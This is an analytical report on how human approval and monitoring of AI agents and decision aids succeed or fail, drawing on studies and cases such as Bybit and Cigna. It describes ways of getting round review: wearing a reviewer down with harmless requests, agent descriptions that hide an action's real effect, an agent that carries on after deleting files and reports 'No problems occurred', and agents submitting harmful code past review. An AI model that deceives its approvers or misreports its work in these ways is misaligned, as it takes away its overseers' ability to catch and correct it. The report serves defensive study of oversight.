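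The cheaper solution is to ask people to approve fewer actions. If the software sends them only 200 of the 2,000 actions, two reviewers can spend 30 seconds on each, but the other 1,800 go ahead without individual review. Turan argues that asking less can sometimes be safer as well as more convenient.

### When more review lowers safety

Turan models a guard, software that scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100. The guard lets actions that score below a threshold go ahead and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The test set contains 125 coding actions, weighted towards hard cases, and Turan labelled 83 as needing approval or a block.

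The reviewer in the model makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews, then becomes less reliable with each one:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

Here *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *r* is the probability of catching a dangerous action. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th request, 60 per cent at the 45th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

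A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalated it or because the reviewer was too tired to notice it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Turan's results for three reviewers were:

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
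|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, a reviewer who sees every action lets more of the dangerous actions through than one who sees about two thirds or three quarters of them. The additional requests are mostly harmless, and reviewing them leaves less attention for the dangerous ones.

Turan makes clear that this is a model, not a human study. The result follows from the assumption that reliability falls with load, and nobody has fitted the two-point drop per review to real people. The modelled reviewer doesn't recover during a session, which may make heavy review look worse than it is. The reviewer also starts out perfect, which makes all review look better than it is. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on, when Turan's reviewer would have caught them all. The percentages in the table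 therefore shouldn't guide anyone's settings, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Sending another class of actions to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer catches more danger in those actions than the added load causes them to miss elsewhere.

An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. Suppose an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88 per cent of routine actions, about 44 harmless requests reach the reviewer first, and with *C* at 25 the malicious one has a 40 per cent chance of getting through. If the guard escalates only 26 per cent, the reviewer sees about 13 harmless requests first and catches the malicious one. The attacker would then need about 100 harmless actions before the method began to work. These figures come from the same simulation and depend on the same assumptions.

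Turan also raises a problem for any measure of discernment. Three simulated reviewers, language models instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, labelled the same 125 actions. The cautious one marked 45 as safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these models did, but whether a request counts as "bad" depends partly on how much risk the person judging it will tolerate. Anthropic's study avoided this problem by planting a command that was clearly dangerous.

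### Evidence that reviewers still judge

Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of plans, so they are willing to say no. A plan differs from a permission prompt in ways that probably matter. It covers a whole piece of work, the user can compare it with what she wanted, and rejecting it may only mean asking for a different approach.

These rejections are weaker evidence that people notice danger. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers interrupt their agents, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. People seem to be better at noticing when an agent departs from what they wanted than when it endangers their systems. Approving a plan also leaves the later actions unexamined. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable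 guide to what it would do.

Another defence of human approval is that results have not worsened. Programmers have long used a slower form of approval, the pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that waits until someone merges it into the main program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, as it should have if reviewers had begun approving much more bad code.

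Over the same period, however, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month while approvals without comment roughly doubled, as one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention. The stable reversal rate may therefore reflect good agents or good automated reviewers more than good human judgment. It is also a coarse measure that misses many defects and incidents, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

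It is hard to tell from review records whether reviewers are becoming careless or learning that the code is good. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Inline comments per review fell by 22 per cent between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

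Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation but can't rule out that the agents improved. The drop in comments is consistent with both, because reviewers also write less when they have fewer objections. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a wider decline. In a sample of at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter, human comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half from early 2024, for both human-written and AI-written code. This is more consistent with a general shortage of time than with growing trust in agents.

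*Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up that began requiring someone other than the author to approve pull requests from every account. Some reviewers clearly raised objections: they requested changes on 18 of 344 pull requests, compared with 12 of 442 before the rule. One engineer had an agent review other agents' work and then checked its findings, so anything the reviewing agent missed could go unexamined. The platform recorded this the same way as any other approval.

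In at least one case, during the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tests in July 2026, a person refused harmful code that an agent had submitted to a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance, not a technical barrier. One refusal can't show how often reviewers succeed, but it does show that a reviewer can stop an agent that is trying to get past review.

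### What a better reviewer could fix

Overload at 2,000 actions an hour is a structural failure, because even the best available reviewer would have only 1.8 seconds for each action. Reducing the number of requests to what the staff can read would fix it, but would not fix a veto window that passes while everyone is asleep.

The 910 approvals of the dangerous command in the 1,053-tester study were failures of attention or skill, or of a design that made the dangerous prompt look like all the others. The position of the gate can't explain them, because the testers who blocked the command faced the same kind of gate in the same place.

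Reid and colleagues suggest a way to tell these causes apart. An organisation plants known errors among the requests, or has people judge real past cases with ample time and resources, then compares the results with what its reviewers catch under their normal load. Errors that people catch only when they have ample time point to load or fatigue. Errors they miss even then point to a lack of skill or information, which shorter shifts won't fix.

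Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss test errors. They also propose tracking whether review times shorten while approval rates stay the same, but warn that this is workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse. These ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, so it is still uncertain how well they work for agent approvals. A finding by Wu and colleagues hints at how to design approvals. Developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

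Training on poor approvals could also teach later versions of an agent to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not something they have observed.

Approval prompts are most worth keeping when they are few and the action is hard to undo. Anthropic is moving its users to automated review but still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The wholesaler could require a prompt for any payment to a new account number and none for filing an invoice. The clerk might then see only a few requests a day and have time to phone the supplier about the €18,400. The agent would file invoices without anyone approving each one.

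## Whether the approver sees what will be done

Even if the wholesaler's clerk gets only five requests a day and reads each one slowly, and the agent can't bypass her, she still judges only what is on her screen. An approval prompt usually contains a description of an action, such as the text of a command or a sentence the agent wrote about it. If the description doesn't match what the action will actually do, such as which files it will delete or whose account will receive the money, she can approve the description without having judged the effect.

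### One command, two effects

The gap between what the approver sees and what will be done is widest for shell commands, which are text instructions to run programs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The first half runs whatever commands the project's Makefile, a text file, lists under "clean". The approval prompt is the same in a project where those commands delete a folder the compiler can recreate as in one where they delete the source code and its whole history.

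Someone who sees only the prompt can't tell the two requests apart, so her *g* and *b* are equal for this pair and her discernment is zero, however skilled she is. She could open the Makefile, but it may start a script that starts another script, or a compiled program that she can't read as text.

This is a failure of information rather than structure. The gate is in the right place, and a clerk who knew what the command would delete could use it well. A better clerk who saw the same thing wouldn't do much better, so the remedy is to change what the clerk sees.

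### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without prompts.) Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent's actions run automatically, and in 31 (including a few of the same reports), the prompt didn't show what the command would do. One such prompt asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but authorises any code inside the script. Long prompts can be just as unclear. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turned a request to replace one word in a file into a dense one-line script and asked the user to approve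 it.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute for seeing the action itself. In 68 per cent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the harm was unrecoverable.

People mostly post about disasters, so we can't tell from these figures how often prompts mislead people. Clearer prompts would probably address the smaller part of the problem, since more than twice as many reports involve automatic approval as an uninformative prompt. Zhong and colleagues think the two are connected, because frequent prompts that explain nothing lead people to switch them off. That is plausible, but counting how often each cause occurs can't establish that one leads to the other.

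Their own remedy, a file system called YoloFS, puts the agent's changes in a holding area after a command runs, where the user reviews what actually changed before making it permanent. This later review can't protect secrets, because nobody can undo the reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

### Running the command before approving it

Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system, Caper, that tries each command out before anyone decides on it:

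1. The software saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command changes, which sensitive files it reads, and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses the record into a short report.
4. An approver compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay. If not, the software restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

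The approvers in these experiments were all AI models rather than people, though two of the systems also used fixed rules. The first test used 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way of doing the job causes harm. Without approval, 19.7 per cent of tasks ended in harm. With five existing systems that decide from text, the figure was between 14.8 and 18.8 per cent, so the best of them prevented about a quarter of the harm. With Caper, it was 6.7 per cent.

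A second test isolates the reason by pairing 102 dangerous tasks with safe twins that have the same request and command and differ only in the code the command runs. TS-Guard, a text-based system, blocked the command in 8.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 8.8 per cent of the safe twins, a discernment of zero. Caper blocked it in 84.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 1.0 per cent of the safe twins, a discernment of about 0.83.

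Wu, Chen and colleagues also varied the information they gave to a single approver model:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects the model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver predicted effects prevented at least as much harm as showing it observed ones, but with predictions it still blocked most of the harmless commands. A developer faced with that many false alarms would probably turn the approver off. Observation mattered because it gave the approver good reason to approve commands.

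Better evidence doesn't replace judgment, however, because an approver still has to recognise when a deletion falls outside the task. With a weaker model as the approver, showing it the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9 to 4.9 per cent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 per cent.

### What people do with better information

The closest evidence on human reviewers comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which reports an experiment with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, which could have happened at the wholesaler, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the instruction.

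Each volunteer used one of four displays and decided on twelve requests, half of them harmful. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Display | Median time | Harmful requests approved (*b*) | Harmless requests approved (*g*) | *g* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.47 |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.55 |
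| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.62 |

For the invoice request, the fourth display showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The volunteer still had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Volunteers who expect trouble in half their requests are likely to be more alert than a clerk who meets one fraud a year. The better displays also took about twice as long to read as the short description, so a company that used them for every request would need about twice as many reviewers.

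### Tying the approval to the action

A good display is no use if the software then does something different from what the approver saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) separates two properties that an approval needs.

*Effect binding* means that an approval is valid for only one exact action. In one design, a gateway on a separate computer stores the agent's request and calculates its digest, a short code that changes if any detail of the request changes. The user's phone signs that digest, and the gateway then executes the stored request. If the agent later submits a different account number, the digests don't match and the gateway doesn't execute the request. European rules for remote payments follow the same principle. The authorisation code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it.

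*Trusted rendering* means that software outside the agent's control produces the approver's display directly from the stored request. The agent's explanation may appear only in a box marked as untrusted. Two different actions must never look the same.

Either property can fail while the other holds. If only rendering fails, the clerk might read "pay the usual supplier" and approve a transfer to a stranger. She might also read and approve the correct account number, but without binding the agent could change it before the money moves. Kodathala and colleagues tested approval mechanisms in widely used agent frameworks. They could measure binding in eight, and in four of those the action could change after approval.

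They also tested rendering, again with AI models as approvers. In one example, an agent that should email a report to the user's boss adds a hidden copy to a stranger and leaves this out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description but refused it when they saw a card made from the actual request. Across 23 harmful requests, the models caught 30 per cent from descriptions and 98 per cent from cards. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests shown on cards, compared with none from descriptions, mostly because they objected to the researchers' placeholder text in the messages.

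A trusted card helps only an approver who relies on it. In a simulation where the approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded with the card, the same as with a description written by the agent. Removing the explanation cut the success rate to 5 per cent. The 15 AI models mostly weren't swayed by the explanation when they had the card, but nobody has tested whether people would be.

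### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its funds in a wallet that required signatures from three of six authorised people, according to Cyfrin, a blockchain security firm. On 21 February 2025, Bybit had scheduled a transfer between two of its own wallets (Bybit, 2025), and three of the six signed what their screens showed as a routine transfer. The transaction they signed actually gave thieves control of the wallet, and the thieves took about $1.5 billion. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

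The gate worked, since no money moved until the required signatures were in place. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) notes that nobody broke the cryptography that required several signers. The gate also had effect binding, because the signatures covered exactly the operation that ran. The rendering failed, because the wallet's interface displayed a different operation.

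Requiring several people to approve is a common safeguard, but it depends on their errors being independent. If three signers each independently had an even chance of noticing a fraud, all three would miss it one time in eight. But if they all trust the same screen and it shows false information, they are likely to miss the fraud together.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. He checked the web address and the destination on his screen, and both looked right. But he said he "didn't check fully" the details on his hardware wallet, a separate device that holds the signing key. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes an investigator who says the signers signed blindly.

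*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains that wallets often show transactions in a machine-readable format that is accurate but hard to interpret without technical expertise. Zhou had one readable display, which was false. His device may have shown the real transaction, but the format was probably hard to read. A closer look at the device could have helped only if he had understood what it showed.

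In May 2026, a group of wallet developers and security firms working with the Ethereum Foundation launched a standard meant to let users see what they are approving. The wallet takes a template, such as "Send {value} to {to}", and fills in the values from the data the user is about to sign. *ERC-7730*, the specification for these templates, requires the wallet to check first that the template applies to that data.

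A template that labels a change of ownership as "Send" would mislead everyone who used it. Under the specification, each application's developers should write its templates, since they know the application best. But they may be mistaken, dishonest or hacked, so independent reviewers vouch for the templates, and each wallet chooses which reviewers to accept. With a template, the signer can read the transaction but has to trust the people who wrote and checked the wording.

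### Effects that a display can't capture

Some actions don't allow a trial run. Caper can undo changes to files, but software can't send €18,400 as a trial and then take it back. Even with files, a trial shows only one run, and a program may behave differently at another time or cause damage only after the trial ends.

Other effects are too complicated to summarise safely. Caper's reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, condensed from 62.5 kilobytes of raw records. When the researchers left out the lines showing how file contents had changed, harm in the paired tasks rose from 7.8 to 13.7 per cent. In the human experiment, stating the consequence worked no better than showing the full log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests in each case.

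A summary can also be wrong without the approver noticing, as happened with Bybit's signers. The volunteers always saw correct statements, but the monitor that would have to produce them in practice missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls for a further study in which some summaries are deliberately false, to test whether reviewers notice.

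For the €18,400 transfer, a trusted card could show the amount, the new account number and a warning that the wholesaler has never paid this account before. All of that would be true whether the supplier had changed banks or a fraudster had written the invoice. Nothing in the company's computers shows which of these happened, so the clerk has to phone the supplier to find out.

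## When a person takes the final decision on AI advice

Instead of requesting the €18,400 transfer, the wholesaler's agent could also give the invoice a fraud score and let the clerk decide whether to pay. Many courts, clinics, schools and benefit offices work this way. An AI system scores a defendant, reads a scan, marks an exercise or assesses a claim, and a judge, doctor, teacher or official decides. The decision requires a person, so the arrangement passes the necessity test. But that person may simply copy the AI's recommendation, formally making the decision without using their own judgment.

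### Judgments a person could have formed alone

Baum and Laux call a judgment *complementary* if the person could in principle have formed the same judgment without the system, and *hybrid* if she could not. In their example of complementary judgment, a judge receives a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. She also weighs the law, the facts and her own impressions, which she could do without the score. In their example of hybrid judgment, a surgeon views the patient with an augmented-reality overlay built from earlier scans, live sensor data and AI tissue labels. The overlay shows her boundaries and danger zones that she couldn't otherwise see.

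A judge who is given an AI score and a surgeon who is guided by an AI overlay are both in the loop, but the judge is better placed to catch a mistake because she can put the score aside and read the file. If the overlay draws the edge of a tumour in the wrong place, the surgeon has little to compare it with. Baum and Laux treat the difference as one of degree. A clinician who works with a risk-prediction system for long enough may come to assess risk the same way the system does, even when she overrules it.

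The test concerns what a person could do, so a judge who copies every risk score still counts as complementary because she could have read the case file. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), which Darapaneni and colleagues summarise, participants made pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without a risk score. The score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

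### Teachers and a wrong mark

Researchers can test whether people use their independence by giving them advice that is plainly wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise marked 5 out of 10, beside a list of which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the work deserved 8 and the mark was harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so it deserved 2 and the mark was lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to attribute the 5 to a colleague or to an AI system. Each teacher then gave her own mark, which would be three points off if she kept the 5.

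| Mark of 5 | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The AI label increased the error on harsh marks by about 22 per cent. It made no detectable difference for lenient marks, but the interval is too wide to rule one out.

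The teachers also did badly when they were given a colleague's mark. They were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, even though the list in front of them gave the answer, so lack of information can't explain the failure. The tendency to stay close to a number already on the page seems to explain more of it than trust in AI does. Real marking is less clear-cut, and the results there could be better or worse.

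Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent. The support for this explanation is weak, because they asked for teachers' opinions of the AI after the marking, and on average teachers rated its ability below a colleague's. The effect looked strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain. Even so, the results don't suggest that enthusiasm for technology makes someone better at checking AI advice.

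### Errors that checkers don't recognise

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and accepted the figure or marked it as wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

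The share of errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Closer attention alone won't fix that, because a reader who doesn't know the rule has no reason to object.

Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They objected less often than the others, so they accepted more wrong figures and more right ones (*b* and *g* both rose, in the notation used for the clerks). Accuracy was 68 per cent with the typing and 66 per cent without it, and the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The typing did not clearly change how well people told right figures from wrong ones. A bonus of £0.75 for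 the most accurate tenth made no real difference.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half the participants answered the questions about attitudes to AI. Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so it doesn't show how they would have done without one.

Training may not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. Those whose version of ChatGPT contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not stop the errors from lowering scores.

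### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Trusting the AI too much is only one way a person can go wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. The radiologists also saw, at random, an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

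The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Giving them the clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The radiologists did take the AI's estimates into account, moving about 18 per cent closer to them. This made their own estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that disease was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure.

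Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. Odds are the probability that disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form, the model is

log(final odds) = *w* × log(AI's evidence) + *v* × log(own odds),

where the AI's evidence is the factor by which its estimate should multiply the odds. Someone who reasons perfectly has *w* and *v* equal to 1. The radiologists' weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own view. Suppose a radiologist thinks disease is 20 per cent likely, and independent evidence from the AI should multiply the odds by ten. She ought to end up at 71 per cent. With the estimated weights she gets to about 35.

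The radiologists also counted some evidence twice, behaving as if the AI's opinion were independent of their own. Both opinions were based on the same X-ray, so a shadow that worried a radiologist had probably already raised the AI's estimate. When the AI's estimate fell between 20 and 60 per cent, seeing it raised the radiologists' own estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

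*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports both kinds of error in a later experiment with online fact-checkers, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight but also made less effort when it was confident. A general warning to trust AI less might help the Greek teachers, who stayed too close to bad advice, but hurt the radiologists, who moved too little towards good advice. Both groups could have made their errors by going part of the way towards any suggestion, whatever its quality.

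The radiology researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. Even if a missed diagnosis is very harmful, their best policy involves a radiologist in only about half the cases. The AI would decide the rest alone, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to keep people in charge. Hospitals shouldn't rely on the exact split today, because the AI dates from 2019 and was given only the X-ray.

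### Whether oversight rules protect bad algorithms

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws a political conclusion from earlier research of this kind. Green collected 41 documents, mostly laws and bills, that call for human oversight of algorithms in government, and makes two claims about them.

1. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking these policies ask of them.
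2. The policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms. An agency that might otherwise have to defend an inaccurate or biased tool can point to the person who takes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and the front-line worker gets the blame when something goes wrong.

A rule against decisions "based solely on automated processing", like the one in the EU's data protection law, gives an agency a reason to add a person whether or not that person improves the decisions. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy.

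The second claim needs more support than the first because it assumes that, without the oversight rule, an agency would face harder questions about its algorithm. The agency might face them, but it might also just automate the decision.

The best reply to Green is to accept the experiments but point out that oversight that failed under their conditions could still work under others. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the worry about legitimizing imperfect systems, but examine how the system's design, the person and the working environment affect whether oversight works. People also know things the algorithm doesn't. The radiologists did better with the clinical history, and some of the Greek teachers wrote that they consider a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. An official who approves an algorithm in advance can't know that a particular claimant will miss a deadline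 because she is in hospital, so someone has to look at her case.

Green would still allow human oversight. Under Green's alternative, *institutional oversight*, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and give evidence that the planned human checks work. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the case for it. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof, and Green is right to put it on the agency. The radiologists had useful information of their own and advice from an accurate AI, but on average the advice didn't help them, so an agency shouldn't assume that its caseworkers will do better.

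### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

A case at the American health insurer Cigna illustrates Green's worry. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them*, describe a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". An algorithm flagged claims for treatments that Cigna didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches, according to former employees.

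Laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to company documents cited in a ProPublica investigation, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

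Nobody can judge a patient's case in 1.2 seconds without opening the file. The doctors could have formed their own judgments, so the arrangement was complementary by Baum and Laux's test, but they didn't use that independence. The denials may still have been right, since a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment can be a good reason to refuse payment. The algorithm may also have been a simple matching rule and not AI in the modern sense.

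Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge let the case continue. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, he also agreed that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

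The California court hasn't decided whether the process was lawful. The two sides were still gathering evidence when they filed *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The proposed timetable allows until March 2027 for arguments on whether the plaintiffs may represent a wider class of patients, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

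### Deciding first, planting errors and recording disagreement

A common proposal is to have people decide before they see the advice, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires of approvers. This ensures that an independent judgment exists, but it may not improve the final decision. One group of 35 radiologists in the experiment always assessed each patient without the AI first, but this didn't teach them how to combine their own view with the AI's. The finding that radiologists gave the AI's evidence low weight comes partly from this group's answers.

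A formula could instead combine the radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best such formula would be more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists, compared with 78 per cent for the AI alone. But the final decision would then come from the formula, and the radiologist would supply only one of its inputs.

Planted errors work well as a measurement, and the experiments with teachers and physicians depended on them, but it is less clear that they make people more careful. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how people handled the other seven. People learn nothing from errors they don't notice, so an employer would probably have to reveal the planted errors afterwards. It would also have to withdraw each one before it affected a real patient or defendant.

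The third proposal is to record disagreement. Baum and Laux suggest that software show where the person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark, to disrupt automation bias. The typing condition in *Bias in the Loop* suggests that people object less when objecting takes more work. If an official enters her own decision before the recommendation appears, the software can record any disagreement without extra effort from her, and a supervisor can see whether she later changed her mind.

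### What a low override rate can prove

An organisation that records when people reject an AI's recommendations can calculate an override rate, the share they reject. A low rate does not prove that the AI is good, as a vendor may claim, or that the people reviewing its advice are not thinking, as a critic may claim.

Suppose three benefit offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and officials in each office override 20 of them.

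| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| C | 200 | 4 | 16 | 2% | 212 |

The override rate alone doesn't show whether officials improve on the AI's decisions. A low rate could come from office A, where the AI is good and officials catch every mistake. It could also come from office B, where the AI is poor and officials notice only a tenth of its errors, perhaps the glaring ones, or from office C, where officials override at random and make the results slightly worse than the AI's alone. A high rate can also come from random overrides, as with the clerk who refused one request in ten at random.

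Telling the offices apart requires knowing which recommendations were right. An auditor could take 50 accepted recommendations from each office and have experienced officials decide the same cases without seeing the AI's advice. If those officials decide correctly, they will find no errors in the sample from office A and about nine or ten in each of the others. Reviewing the 20 overrides in each office would distinguish B from C, because all 20 were justified in B and only four in C.

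Time records are mostly useful for identifying reviews that were too short. An average of 1.2 seconds rules out any reading of the file, but a long time doesn't show that anyone judged well. *Bias in the Loop* found almost no correlation between the time people spent and their accuracy.

The audit also depends on fresh officials who can decide without the AI. That works for benefit claims and the judge's cases but not for the surgeon, because a colleague without the overlay couldn't see what she saw, and a colleague with it would be shown the same mistake.

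## Human-on-the-loop: monitoring, intervening and stopping

A caseworker who copies an AI's recommendation still has to enter it before anything happens. The wholesaler's agent could instead send the €18,400 itself while the clerk watches a log with a stop button beside it. She would then be on the loop rather than in it, because the agent can send the money even when she isn't watching.

### Watching live and reviewing afterwards

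*Monitoring* means following a system while it runs, with the power to step in, as a clerk might do by watching its log. *After-the-fact review* means examining records of finished work, as an auditor does with a ledger at the end of the month, and then correcting the results or the system.

Neither makes human judgment necessary for the action. This is deliberate, so that the system can work without waiting, but it means the system treats a lack of objection as approval. A payment that the clerk examined and accepted leaves the same record as one that went out while she was at lunch, because she objected to neither. To tell them apart, the company would have to record what she looked at as well as what she stopped.

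Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, expect after-the-fact review to become more common as AI systems act more independently, because reviewers don't have to keep pace with the system. They can also work from a sample. If a reviewer checks a random share *s* of all actions and always recognises a certain fault, the probability that she finds at least one of its *k* occurrences is

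1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

A reviewer who checks 5 per cent of actions has a 92 per cent chance of finding a fault that occurred 50 times, but only a 5 per cent chance of finding one that occurred once. She will therefore probably catch an agent that keeps misfiling invoices but miss a single payment to a fraudster.

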